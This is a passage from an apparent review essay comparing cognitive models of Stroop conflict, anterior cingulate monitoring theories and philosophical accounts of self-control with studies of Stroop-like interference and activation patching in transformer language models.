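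Recordings in monkeys show when such signals occur. *Functional architecture of executive control and associated event-related potentials in macaques* describes 75 neurons that became more active when a monkey successfully cancelled a planned movement. In 71 of them, the extra activity began after the time the monkey needed to stop, on average about 90 milliseconds later, which was too late to help on the same trial. This timing fits a monitor that adjusts control for the next trial, but it also fits a signal that merely registers what has happened.

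Conflict also affects neurons outside the ACC. Yao and Vanduffel (2024), in *Conflict detection and resolution in macaque frontal eye fields*, recorded from an area that helps direct the eyes. Neurons there responded to conflict about 100 milliseconds after the stimulus that caused it, much sooner than human scalp recordings had suggested. If areas that choose an action can detect conflict themselves, a person might not need a central monitor to resolve it, and damage to the ACC might do less harm than the theory predicts.

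None of these recordings shows that a neuron calculates energy, or that control on the next trial depends on that neuron's activity. Neurons that respond to difficulty, surprise or the chance of a mistake could behave in much the same way.

### Other theories of the ACC

Some theories hold that the ACC predicts outcomes and responds when they differ from its prediction. Beldzik and colleagues describe one such "action-outcome predictor" theory as a development of the conflict hypothesis, prompted partly by the findings on time on task. Recordings in rats fit the idea. Neuroscience News' *Decoding Brain Function* (2017) reports that ACC neurons encoded the outcome the animal expected and then shifted to encoding the actual one. The researchers suggest that this shift may produce a voltage that scalp electrodes detect when events violate a person's expectations.

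Prediction explains some earlier results more simply than conflict does. Surprise could account for the extra ACC activity that Carter and colleagues found on rare incongruent trials and attributed to weak control. It could also account for the response to rare stimuli in tasks with only one response, without the competing decision units that Jones and colleagues had to add to their model. However, incongruent trials still produce more activity when they are as common as congruent trials, so surprise at a rare stimulus can't be the whole explanation.

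Other researchers think the ACC helps decide what is worth doing. In *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition*, Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014) had people choose between gambles and found ACC signals that reflected how much pressure they were under to take an unlikely option. In *Anterior cingulate cortex provides the neural substrates for feedback-driven iteration*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) found neurons in mice that carry the outcome of one trial into the animal's valuation of the next. These cells could link trials, as the conflict theory requires, but they carry information about reward.

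A broader theory, the expected value of control, keeps conflict as one signal among several. It holds that the ACC weighs the likely benefit of stronger control against the effort involved. Cipolotti and colleagues note that the most recent form of the conflict theory replaces the "detector" of conflict with an "evaluator", but they don't think this solves the theory's problems. They argue that whether two actions conflict depends on the state of the whole system, including the controller that the detector is supposed to guide.

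The theories are hard to tell apart because incongruent trials involve more conflict than congruent ones and are also slower, more effortful and more likely to end in a mistake. According to *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks*, a 2021 review, it is still highly debated whether the ACC responds to conflict or to one of these other features. Each theory can also accommodate many of the others' results. Running the Stroop task again can't separate theories that make the same predictions for it, which is partly why researchers have turned to studies of gambling, rewards and single neurons.

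### The loop and the pathways

These disputes threaten two claims. The first is that the ACC is the monitor. The lesion studies are the strongest evidence against it, since a region that people can lose without a clear change in Stroop performance is unlikely to be the only source of the signal. The second is that conflict on one trial strengthens control on the next. This could be true even if the first claim is false, because another region, or several together, could do the monitoring. But if Schmidt is right, there may be no loop from conflict to control in any region, and people would be following learned pairings, timing and expectations.

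The explanation of interference depends on neither claim. The 1990 network has no monitor and no part that represents the ACC, yet a conflicting word slows its colour naming. Its account requires training to change which response interferes with which, and MacLeod and Dunbar's shape-naming experiment showed that it does. Schmidt's criticism also depends on people learning associations between words and responses, and he accepts that people can direct their attention to suit a task. He suggests that they may turn this control on when a task contains conflicting stimuli and leave it on, without adjusting it after every trial. The task-demand units in the 1990 network work in roughly this way, keeping the same strength for as long as the instruction applies.

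Gehring and Fencsik found evidence in people's hand muscles that two responses can be active at once, which adds to the evidence from the ACC.

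## Is the conflict in these models literal?

Conflict is literal in the recurrent Stroop network, because two responses are active together and each weakens the other. The 1990 network only adds up signals of opposite sign. Each network contains two processes because its designers built them in, and neither contains two desires.

### Why count two processes in one network?

Cohen and colleagues treat a process as whatever runs along a pathway, so their 1990 network contains two processes. Pathways can meet anywhere after the first sensory stage, but the two in this network have separate input and intermediate units, so neither affects the other before the response stage.

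The two pathways also have separate training histories. Backpropagation changes a connection in proportion to the activation of the unit that sends the signal. When the network is trained to read a word, the colour inputs are at zero and the intermediate colour units are at about 0.02, so the colour connections hardly change.

Finally, either pathway can keep working while the other is damped. The task-demand units damp one pathway on every trial. If the word pathway were deleted, the network in the worked example would name the red ink of the word "green" in 20.9 cycles instead of 38.1, as fast as if there were no word, but it could no longer read. If the colour pathway were deleted instead, the network could still read but could no longer name ink colours.

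The grounds for counting two processes in the model are strong because its designers built in two pathways. Training set only the strength of the connections along each pathway. The model can therefore be used to show that two such pathways would produce the Stroop pattern, but not that a brain or another network has them. A trained transformer, by contrast, has no labelled pathways.

Even in the designed models, the separation isn't always this clean. Cohen and Huston's recurrent network has two-way connections, so activity that starts with the ink can reach the word units through the responses. Botvinick and colleagues note that its pathways meet in other layers as well as at the response. In their own word-completion model, "FISH" and "FIND" share the letter units for F and I, which are the only letters the network receives. Botvinick and colleagues still describe the competition between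 the two words as interference between pathways. Their idea of conflict therefore requires two incompatible results, but not two separate processes like those in the 1990 network.

### The case for literal conflict

The best case for literal conflict comes from the recurrent network. Its responses exclude each other, both are active, and each reduces the other.

In the two-response example, with an input of 2 to "red" and 1 to "green", the responses settle at 0.78 and 0.36. If we cut the inhibitory connections between them, they settle at 0.88 and 0.73. Each response is weaker because the other is active, whether or not we call this conflict.

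Conflict in this sense also begins and ends at particular times, and some evidence suggests this happens in people. Botvinick and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which people had to wait two seconds before responding. Their mistakes didn't produce the usual error-related negativity, presumably because the competition was over by then. Another study found the negativity even after correct responses, if people went on to reverse them. Both results are consistent with responses overlapping temporarily, although neither study measured the overlap directly.

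### Is it only addition?

One objection is that the response units in the 1990 network just add up their inputs. The ink contributes 1.04 to the correct response and the conflicting word subtracts 0.50, leaving 0.54. A fainter colour with no word could put the unit in the same state, so the unit's state doesn't show that two sources disagreed.

Two opposing influences are still real when they are added together, just as both sides in a tug-of-war are pulling even though the rope moves according to the difference between them. In the network, switching off the word pathway would raise the total from 0.54 to 1.04. If the total were low only because the colour was faint, switching off that pathway would make no difference. This is enough to establish interference, because it shows that a second source weakens the correct response.

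It isn't enough to establish co-activation in the sense that Botvinick and colleagues use in their models. The two responses have no connection between them, so the energy is zero on every trial. We could ignore the missing weight and simply multiply the two activations, but the results would be hard to interpret as conflict:

| Stimulus (colour naming) | "Red" response | "Green" response | Product |
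|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red ink alone | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| "Red" in red ink | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| "Green" in red ink | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

In this two-colour network, whatever excites one response inhibits the other by about the same amount, so the two activations always add up to 1 and a single number describes both. Their product is highest before any stimulus appears, when each is at its resting level of 0.50. The accumulators use only the difference between the responses. The conflicting word reduces the correct response's lead, but it leaves the competing "green" response below its resting level.

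Some networks do preserve a sign of disagreement when they add inputs. Botvinick and colleagues describe a model from the late 1980s by Schneider and Detweiler, in which each message is a vector, a pattern of activity across many units. When two messages reach the same module, it adds them. Two messages of length 1 produce a vector of length 2 if they are identical, 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite. The model uses a short result as a signal that more control is needed. This signal is imperfect because two weak messages that agree would also produce a short vector.

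### Does anything use the measurement?

One could also object that energy exists only in the theorist's calculations. Botvinick and colleagues acknowledge that most discussions treat energy purely as an "analytical device", but they suggest that the mind might actually monitor what energy measures.

In earlier research on reading, Borowsky and Masson (1996) measured energy in a model that read single words and found that it was higher for made-up words than for real ones. They proposed that people might use this difference to judge whether a word is familiar. Energy could therefore signal unfamiliarity in one system and conflict in another, depending on how the system uses it.

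The objection succeeds against monitored conflict but not against co-activation. The two responses in the recurrent network weaken each other whether or not anyone calculates their energy, so the first simulations by Botvinick and colleagues contain real but unmonitored conflict. In the second set, an equation outside the network updates control, so the network and the program together do the monitoring.

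Soar, a problem-solving program from 1987, is a clearer case of a system responding to its own conflicts. When it selects two incompatible rules at once, it reaches an impasse, which triggers further problem-solving. The conflict has this effect without a theorist having to measure it.

### Is every uncertain choice a conflict?

The theory counts choosing between equally good answers as conflict, as the word-completion simulation showed. Botvinick and colleagues also apply it to an experiment in which people moved a joystick in any of four directions. The ACC was more active when people chose the direction freely than when they repeated one movement, although no direction was wrong.

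The theory also explains why such conflict can disappear with practice. In a 1994 study, people named a verb for each noun on a list. After several rounds with the same nouns, the extra ACC activity was no longer detectable, but it returned with a new list. Practice had presumably made one verb dominant for each noun.

The co-activation of possible words in the word-completion model can reasonably be called conflict, since the words inhibit each other. But the model doesn't show interference in the sense used here, because the task has no single correct response for another word to weaken. The 1990 network, by contrast, shows interference without this kind of co-activation.

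Botvinick and colleagues mention a simple way to detect conflict in a feed-forward network. Under certain conditions, each output's activation is the probability that its answer is right, so a low value for the most active output indicates low confidence and therefore conflict. This test is too broad for a language model's next-token probabilities, because every uncertain prediction would count as a conflict.

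Entropy has the same problem. If a model splits its probability evenly between "sofa" and "couch", the entropy is 1 bit. In Wang's "doctor" test, where "forest" was about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", the entropy over those two words is about 0.004 bits. Entropy is therefore more than 200 times higher for a harmless choice between synonyms than for a prompt in which a familiar association demonstrably interferes.

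Entropy also fails as a measure of conflict when the habitual response almost completely displaces the instructed one. A model that gives "hospital" a probability of 99 percent has the same entropy as one that gives "forest" 99 percent, although only the first goes against the instruction.

This objection rules out using spread-out probabilities as evidence of conflict. It doesn't count against co-activation in the recurrent models, because that co-activation depends on units that inhibit each other.

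### Response conflict and conflict between desires

Someone who wants pie but also wants to stay on a diet is in conflict in a richer sense than someone naming the colour of a word. Desires concern outcomes, and the same desire can lead to many actions, such as walking to the refrigerator or calling a waiter. The network's word pathway, by contrast, only turns particular words into particular responses. The network's only representation of a goal is a task-demand unit set from outside, and no outcome matters to it.

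Sripada (2021), in *The atoms of self-control*, connects the two kinds of conflict through what he calls response pulses. These states typically last hundreds of milliseconds and dispose a person to make a simple response, such as reading a word or looking at a moving object. A pulse is somewhat like a desire to act immediately, but it arises regardless of the person's goals. Even after hundreds of Stroop trials, people still have to override the pulse to read the word.

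Sripada concludes that people can control these pulses but can't directly control the habits that produce them. Similarly, the instruction in the 1990 network changes how active the word pathway is but doesn't change its trained weights.

Emotions and cravings also produce response pulses, in streams that can last for minutes or hours. Sripada's example is a man whose boss has humiliated him at a meeting. Back at his desk, he keeps noticing his co-workers' voices, remembering the meeting and imagining revenge. On Sripada's account, self-control is a skilled sequence of small acts of control over pulses like these. This explains why it sounds odd to say that someone doing the Stroop task is exercising self-control, since the pulse they resist doesn't come from an emotion or craving.

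If Sripada is right, the Stroop task involves one component of a conflict between desires, but not the desires themselves. He cites evidence that people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do worse on such tasks. But in people without psychiatric disorders, performance on these tasks correlates only modestly with measures of self-control. Sripada suggests that the tasks are too easy to reveal ordinary differences. Alternatively, the tasks may lack much of what makes self-control hard.

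Sripada also describes the brain's monitor as detecting when response pulses conflict with a person's goals. The monitor in the 2001 models measures only energy, which is the same whether "red" is at 0.78 and "green" at 0.36 or the other way round. Energy therefore doesn't indicate which response the instruction favours, or whether that response is losing. Detecting a conflict with a goal would require comparing the responses with that goal, which these models don't do.

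A conflict between tasks would come closer to a conflict between goals. Botvinick and colleagues point out that some studies found more ACC activity for a matching colour word than for a neutral stimulus, even though a matching word doesn't call for a different response. They suggest that the word may draw people towards reading, which competes with colour naming.

Rogers and Monsell found behavioural evidence of such competition in 1995. People switched between classifying numbers as odd or even and letters as consonants or vowels, using the same two buttons for both tasks. Displays that contained both a number and a letter caused interference even when both called for the same button.

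Cohen and Huston's network could represent competition between tasks, because its two task-demand units inhibit each other. But Botvinick and colleagues measured energy only among the response units. Even if both task units were active, the network would contain two competing instructions and no basis of its own for favoring either.

### Does conflict need two systems?

In 1986, Norman and Shallice proposed a model with two different systems. As Botvinick and colleagues summarise it, a routine process called contention scheduling selects among familiar patterns of action and prevents conflicts between them. A supervisory attentional system monitors this process and intervenes when it is inadequate.

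The competing patterns all belong to the routine system. The supervisory system helps one of them win but doesn't compete with them. A theory can therefore have two systems without placing the conflict between them. Similarly, the two competing pathways in the 1990 network are of the same kind.

Sripada (2012), in *How is Willpower Possible?*, argues that in some cases the conflict does lie between two systems. He begins with a puzzle. If people always do what they most want, it seems impossible for them to resist their strongest desire, but they don't need willpower to resist a weaker one.

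In one of Sripada's examples, a man named Mike, who is terrified of dogs, is sitting on his boss's sofa when a Labrador starts pawing at his legs. His strongest desire is to flee, but he thinks it would be best to stay, and he forces himself to remain there for several minutes. Sripada explains this by dividing motivation into a deliberative system and an emotional one. Only desires in the deliberative system count for or against using willpower, so Mike can try to resist his desire to flee even if it is his strongest overall.

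Other philosophers explain self-control without this division. Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith argue that resisting a desire isn't an intentional action. Someone tempted by cookies may find themselves thinking of the cookies as lumps of fat, which weakens the desire. Alfred Mele treats self-control as an action, but one that a person performs while acting on the stronger desire. A man can keep watching television while telling himself to get up, and the command may then change what he most wants. Sripada objects that, on Mele's account, Mike would at least have to start fleeing. This objection is serious only if people can resist their strongest desire for minutes without acting on it at all, which is the point in dispute.

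Explanations of giving in to temptation differ in a similar way. Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* summarizes the views of several philosophers and psychologists. In its account, Neil Levy attributes giving in to a shift in judgment, while Nora Heinzelmann uses delay discounting, a theory of how preferences change and sometimes reverse over time. Neither explanation requires two incompatible desires to be at full strength at once, since a person could want one thing now and another later. Agnes Moors's view is the closest of these to the Stroop networks. She proposes that stimulus-driven and goal-directed processes run in parallel and compete, and that both can be automatic.

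The 1990 network produces whichever response has more support at that moment, which leaves only the question of why the colour-naming unit is on. The corresponding puzzle about willpower in people is what could motivate someone to resist their strongest desire, and philosophers disagree about the answer. The puzzle doesn't arise for the network because the modellers turn on the unit themselves. If the word overrides the instruction in such a network, it is because the trained response had more support than the instructed one, and this can happen without the network wanting either response.

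## Do transformers show Stroop-like interference?

Transformers show interference on Stroop-like tests, but the amount varies widely between models and tasks. A conflicting word or letter often makes small open models give the wrong answer, while some larger ones are almost as accurate as people. The 1990 model's central prediction, that a more strongly trained habit interferes more, holds for three of the four kinds of material researchers have compared, but not for the kind closest to the Stroop task.

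### Colour labels in text

*CogBattery* gave a text version of the Stroop task to 54 open-weight models from 23 families, ranging from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. Each trial paired a colour word with a label for its colour, and the model had to give the label and ignore the word. The trial sequences and the human results came from an earlier study of people.

| | Accuracy, congruent | Accuracy, incongruent | Gave the word on incongruent trials |
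|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |

Conflict lowered the models' accuracy by 37 percentage points and people's by 5. In about five-sixths of their mistakes on incongruent trials, the models gave the word itself, so most of the mistakes weren't random. Models in every family gave the word more often than people did.

These averages combine small and large models, whose results differed. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, interference was only 4.3 points greater than in people (95 percent interval −3.1 to 14.2), and only three of the nine showed more interference than people did. However, in a statistical analysis of all 54 models, size was not reliably related to interference, so it isn't clear that size explains the difference.

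Reading the word gives the right answer on every congruent trial, so high accuracy on those trials doesn't show that a model understood the instruction. The test had no neutral trials, so the 37-point drop combines the harm from conflicting words with any help from matching ones. Models that were better at repeating lists of digits also tended to do better on the Stroop task (a correlation of 0.44), whereas in people the two were almost unrelated (0.06). A model's Stroop score may therefore partly reflect general competence.

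The text version also removes the perceptual part of the task. People have to name a colour they see, which they have practised much less than reading. In the text version, the colour is already a word, so the model only has to repeat the correct one of two words in the prompt. It isn't obvious that training has made either word easier to repeat than the other. Models often pick the wrong word, but this is weak evidence that a stronger habit is responsible.

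### Flankers

A similar problem affects the flanker task. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on rows of letters. X and C called for one response, and B and a fourth letter called for the other, so "X X C X X" was congruent and "B B C B B" was incongruent. The study used thirty versions of the prompt because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers.

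The models were right on 40 to 60 percent of incongruent trials, compared with 93 to 96 percent for people. Even when a model answered correctly, it gave the correct answer a lower probability if the neighbouring letters conflicted with it, so counting errors misses some of the interference.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, was right on 94 percent of congruent trials and 47 percent of incongruent ones. Guessing between the two possible responses would produce about 50 percent on both, so it can't explain the 94 percent. The results look as if the model followed the middle letter about half the time and the flankers otherwise.

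In the arrow flanker task in *CogBattery*, conflict increased errors by 12.5 percentage points in the models and 5.9 in people, a difference that was not statistically reliable. But only 18 of the 54 models did better than chance when all the arrows pointed the same way, and conflict can't lower accuracy much in a model that is already close to guessing. Among those 18 models, conflict increased errors by 32 points more than it did in people.

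The flankers are the same kind of symbol as the target, and training doesn't particularly favour the letters at the sides. The interference probably occurs because the model has difficulty selecting the right position, or because there are four flankers and only one target. Flanker results therefore show that irrelevant input can determine a model's answer, but they don't test whether a heavily trained pathway dominates a weaker one.

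De Langis and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason was right on 91 percent of incongruent trials, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary version. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reasoning raised accuracy from 64 to 98.5 percent. These models wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens for a choice that people make in less than half a second. They wrote as much on congruent trials as on incongruent ones, so their reasoning length didn't show the delay that conflict causes in people.

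### Coloured words in images

Models that accept images can take a version of the test much closer to Stroop's own. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2026), Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan tested two commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They showed each model images containing one to forty words and told it to either read the words or name their colours.

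According to the journal's news release on EurekAlert!, *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o correctly named the ink colours of conflicting words 91 percent of the time in lists of five words. Its accuracy fell to 57 percent with ten words and 15 percent with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words but fell to 24 percent with forty. When a list mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones dropped to almost zero.

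*Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports even lower accuracy on forty conflicting words, at 1 percent for GPT-4o and 10 percent for Claude. The mixed lists may explain the lower figures, but both sets of figures show a severe decline.

According to Dolan, the models were almost perfect at naming the colours of strings of Xs, so the decline depended on the presence of readable words. List length alone doesn't explain it, although long lists are harder for several reasons, such as keeping track of which word comes next.

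The abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, also reports that the models, like people, read words almost perfectly whether or not the ink matched, but conflicting words badly disrupted their colour naming. The 1990 network produces this asymmetry because its reading connections are stronger. Patel says that AI models, like people, have much more training in reading words than in naming colours. This explanation is plausible and fits the results, but his group didn't test it directly by varying the amount of training.

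Other studies show how much the instruction's wording matters. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used 100 images, 90 of them incongruent, and asked "What color is the word in this image?" Accuracy on the ink colour ranged from 24 to 97 percent. The question was deliberately ambiguous because it could also mean the colour the word names, so a model that answered with the word hadn't necessarily failed to follow an instruction. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* avoided this ambiguity by telling the models not to read the words.

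But a clear instruction doesn't always solve the problem. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models*, one model still reached only 31 percent accuracy when the prompt told it to ignore the written word and give only the ink colour. Another prompt raised that to 60 percent.

Without a control that contains no text, a lack of colour vocabulary can also look like interference in image tests, because both lower accuracy on coloured words. In *What Color Is the Text?* (2025), three models correctly named fewer than 12 percent of 59 plain, text-free colour patches. The expected answers included shades such as "denim", for which a model might reasonably say "blue". Two of the models named 91 to 100 percent correctly when there were only 11 basic colours.

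#### Newer commercial models

Patel and his colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025. TechRadar reports that these models were only slightly better than the older ones, though the sample was smaller. Patel told Dolan that the models that can write and run programs tended to solve the task perfectly when they did so. He considers this a way of avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the word. Still, it shows that the system people use can succeed at a task even when the model alone fails.

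Some models of the same generation showed less interference in another kind of test. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapted the implicit association test, in which the sorting rules either agree or clash with familiar associations, such as the one between men and careers. In the test of gender and careers, Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less likely to follow the rules when they clashed with the associations. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 showed minimal interference. GPT-5 struggled with long lists of coloured words but had almost no trouble with this test, which suggests that resistance to interference depends on the task. The newer successors to all these models may behave differently.

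### Familiar words with new meanings

Wang's word-redefinition test measures interference more precisely than the Stroop adaptations because it compares the same two answers with and without the familiar word. In the "doctor" example, "forest" is the target and "hospital", which fits the word's ordinary meaning, is the distractor.

For each prompt, Wang calculates the target's lead over the distractor:

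S = ln P(target) − ln P(distractor)

The interference is the average lead in the control prompts minus the lead in the conflict prompt:

Δ = average S(control) − S(conflict)

The lead is measured in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. A lead of 1 nat means that the target is about 2.7 times as probable as the distractor, and a lead of 2 nats means about 7.4 times. For "doctor" in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the lead averaged 16.64 nats over six control words and was 8.03 nats in the conflict prompt, so the interference was 8.61 nats.

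The full set has 176 items. Wang presented each one in four ways: as a rule in a game, a glossary entry, a technical convention and a definition that applied to one passage. Wang tested eleven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including base and instruction-trained versions. All eleven showed interference on average, from 1.31 nats in the instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 in the base Qwen2.5-7B. The familiar word therefore cut the target's advantage by a factor of about 4 to 15. The "doctor" example is much more extreme than the average.

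Around a fifth of the individual comparisons showed no interference or the opposite effect. Other things being equal, the interference was weaker in larger models, and 0.74 nats weaker in models trained to follow instructions.

Interference also varied with the form of the instruction, averaging 3.15 nats when the new meaning was a rule in a game and 1.75 when it was a technical convention. The words and their ordinary associations were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. In the 1990 model, too, interference depends on the strength of both the instruction and the competing pathway. But the prompts also differed in wording and structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the strength of the instruction.

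### Does a stronger habit interfere more?

Wang's data are also relevant to the 1990 model's prediction about pathway strength, if a language model's ordinary preference for the distractor is used as a measure of strength. A separate prompt without any redefinition, such as "a word related to doctor is", measured how much more probable the distractor "hospital" was than "forest" in the language model's output. If this ordinary preference causes the interference, items with a stronger preference should show more interference.

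Across all the items, transformers showed Stroop-like interference. After controlling for word frequency, prompt form, model size and several other factors, each additional nat of preference for the distractor was associated with 0.114 nats more interference. This relation is weak compared with the range of preferences. A distractor whose ordinary advantage is 10 nats greater (a factor of about 22,000) is associated with only about 1.1 nats more interference (a factor of about 3). The instruction seems to block most of the ordinary preference.

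The result changes when the four kinds of item are analysed separately.

| Kind of redefinition | Items | Example | Distractor | Average interference (nats) | Added interference per nat of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 80 | "small" means "big" | "tiny" | 1.16 | 0.026 |
| Unrelated word | 36 | "apple" means "river" | "fruit" | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Another sense or entity | 30 | "jaguar" means "car" | "animal" | 2.66 | 0.150 |
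| Technical meaning | 30 | "thread" means "process" | "sewing" | 2.54 | 0.185 |

The prediction holds for the last three kinds but not for opposites, where the slope can't be distinguished from zero. This is unlikely to be due to a shortage of data, because there are more opposites than any other kind of item. The reported p-value of 0.235 implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.07, well below the slopes for the other kinds.

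This failure is a problem for the parallel because Wang considers opposites the closest equivalent to the Stroop task. The familiar word does interfere when the task is to give opposites. But the 1990 model would lead us to expect the amount of interference to depend on how strongly the transformer ordinarily prefers that word, and it doesn't.

The difference may come from the test. The prompts for opposites ask for "a synonym of" the word, while the others ask for "a word related to" it, and Wang notes that the study can't separate the effect of this wording from that of using opposites. "Small" is also closely associated with "big" in ordinary text, so a familiar word might help the target as well as the distractor. That would reduce interference and could hide the effect of habit. Testing opposites with both prompts would show whether the wording is responsible.

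Even where the prediction holds, the evidence is a correlation across words. MacLeod and Dunbar ran a stronger test by changing the amount of practice, and they saw the interference reverse. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to train it on one association for different lengths of time and then redefine the word. Wang cites a related result by Cheng and colleagues (2026), who used a second network to generate quick changes to a model's weights. The changes failed more often when they conflicted with a stronger preference in the original model.

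### Restoring the lost lead

Probabilities show that a familiar word interferes, but not how. To find out how, Wang used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another and observing how the output changes. If copying an activation from the control prompt removes the interference, that activation carries information relevant to the interference.

Suppose the conflict prompt says that "small" means "big" in a game and then asks for a synonym of "small". The control says that "thing" means "big" and asks for a synonym of "thing". Wang copied the residual stream at three positions: the word being defined, the target in the definition ("big") and the word in the question. The measure of success was

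recovery = (patched lead − conflict lead) / (control lead − conflict lead)

If the target leads by 6 in the control prompt and by 4 in the conflict prompt, a patch that raises the conflict lead to 5 has a recovery of 0.5. A recovery of 1 means that the patch removed all the interference, and a negative value means that it increased the interference.

Patching all three positions gave an average recovery of 0.92 to 1.06 in the five models tested. At the same layer, the best pair of positions gave only 0.59 to 0.89. In every model, the best pair was the two positions where "small" had replaced the neutral word.

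Patching those two positions predictably helps, because the prompts differ only there before the first layer, and replacing both at that point would turn the conflict prompt into the control. The result for "big" is more informative because the word is the same in both prompts. Patching it as well improved recovery, even at the second or third layer in three of the models. By then, its activation already contained information from the word before it, and this information affected the answer. In the 1990 network, by contrast, the word and colour pathways don't affect each other until they reach the responses.

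#### Does lowering the distractor help?

To test the role of "big", Wang kept the other two patches but took the activation for "big" from another item, such as one where a word meant "cold". Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and the average became negative in every model. Taking all three activations from another item also worsened the results.

The changes in the logits show why. The following table gives the averages for the base version of Gemma-2-2B.

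| Source of the patch | Change in target logit | Change in distractor logit | Change in target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three positions from the same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| "Big" position from another item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |
| All three positions from another item | −7.95 | −5.81 | −2.14 |

All three patches lowered the distractor's logit. The two that used another item lowered it more, but they lowered the target's logit by even more, so the target fell relative to the distractor. The same held in the other four models. Measuring only the distractor's logit would have made the least helpful patches look the most effective.

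Weakening the distractor alone could still work. The unsuccessful patches also weakened the target, and they copied in an activation that usually came from a different target word. Unsurprisingly, the model stopped favouring "big" after the patch replaced it in the definition with information about another word. Wang acknowledges that a better comparison would use another item with the same target.

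Individual logits are also hard to interpret, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. When the target's and distractor's logits both fall by several nats, part of the drop may be a shift shared by the whole vocabulary. Such a shift doesn't change the target's lead over the distractor.

### Are there two rival pathways?

In the simplest version of the two-pathway picture, the familiar meaning of "small" supports "tiny" while the instruction supports "big", and removing the first leaves the second intact. The successful patch in Gemma-2-2B looks much like this, since the distractor fell and the target barely moved. In three of the other models, the target fell by 1.4 to 1.8 nats and the distractor fell by more. In the instruction-trained Qwen model, the target fell by 7 nats and the distractor by 11. In all five models, the target gained relative to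 the distractor because the distractor fell further, as we would expect if the familiar word had been supporting the distractor.

But the patches don't reveal two separate pathways. The word "small" activates its usual meaning and is also part of the instruction that gives it a new one. To follow the instruction, the model has to link "small" to "big" and use that link when it reaches the question. Unlike a task-demand unit in the 1990 network, Wang's definition supplies the answer itself, so the habit and the instruction can't be separated as cleanly.

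A familiar word could therefore interfere by increasing support for "tiny" or by weakening the connection between "small" and "big". The effect of patching "big" shows that the familiar word changes how the network represents the definition, so the second possibility is worth taking seriously. But the logits provide little direct evidence for it, because the successful patch hardly ever raised the target's logit.

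The experiment also covers a narrow range of cases. The five models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, are much smaller than the commercial models in the image tests. All the items were opposites presented as rules in a game, and Wang included only those that had already shown interference. The strength of the habit didn't predict interference for opposites, so the patches can't explain why it does for other kinds of items.

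#### Attention heads for memory and context

Earlier research gives more direct support for distinct influences inside a transformer. It concerns prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training. For instance, a model might be told that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asked where it is. The memorised answer is "Paris", and the in-context answer is "Rome".

According to Wang's summary, three studies identified attention heads that promote either memorised or in-context answers: Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), Ortu and colleagues' *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) and Jin and colleagues' *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024). Both kinds of head add to the same residual stream, so a single forward pass can contain contributions that favour different answers. This is closer to the two pathways of the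 1990 model than anything the output probabilities can show.

McDougall and colleagues found in 2024 that some attention heads influence a model's choice by lowering the logit of a wrong token, which they call copy suppression. A head that appears to favour the in-context answer might therefore mainly be suppressing the memorised one. The effect would resemble that of inhibition in the recurrent Stroop network, but the two answers wouldn't have to inhibit each other.

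Later studies have looked beyond individual heads. Zhao and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into a larger set of features that are often easier to interpret. By changing some of these features, they could steer a model towards either the memorised answer or the one in the context. Abdelsalam and colleagues (2026) used patching to find activations that affect the outcome when parts of a computer program have conflicting meanings. Both studies suggest that researchers can find and alter internal states that help decide such conflicts, although a state that affects the choice isn't necessarily a separate process.

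The studies of attention heads mostly concern facts about people, places and other entities, or claims in documents. Processing a newly defined word may depend on different parts of the network. At each position, Wang patched the whole residual stream, which combines the output of every earlier attention head and feed-forward block, so the experiment can't show whether some heads carry the old meaning of "small" while others carry the new one.

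## Does a transformer have control units or a conflict monitor?

Parts of a transformer act somewhat like the task-demand units of the 1990 network, but the evidence for a conflict monitor is much weaker. Attention heads and stored representations of the instruction provide the best evidence of control. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Xiaoyang Hu found that most models improved after an incongruent word, as people do. But the features Hu linked to this change look more like control units than a conflict monitor.

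### Tests for control and monitoring

A control unit should change how strongly the answer depends on a pathway, without favouring any particular answer. The colour-naming unit in the 1990 network does this. When the ink is red, the activations of the two intermediate colour units differ by 0.14 with the colour-naming unit off and by 0.80 with it on, so turning it on gives the ink nearly six times as much effect on the responses. With the colour-naming unit on and no stimulus, the two intermediate units are equally active and their effects cancel, so neither answer is favoured.

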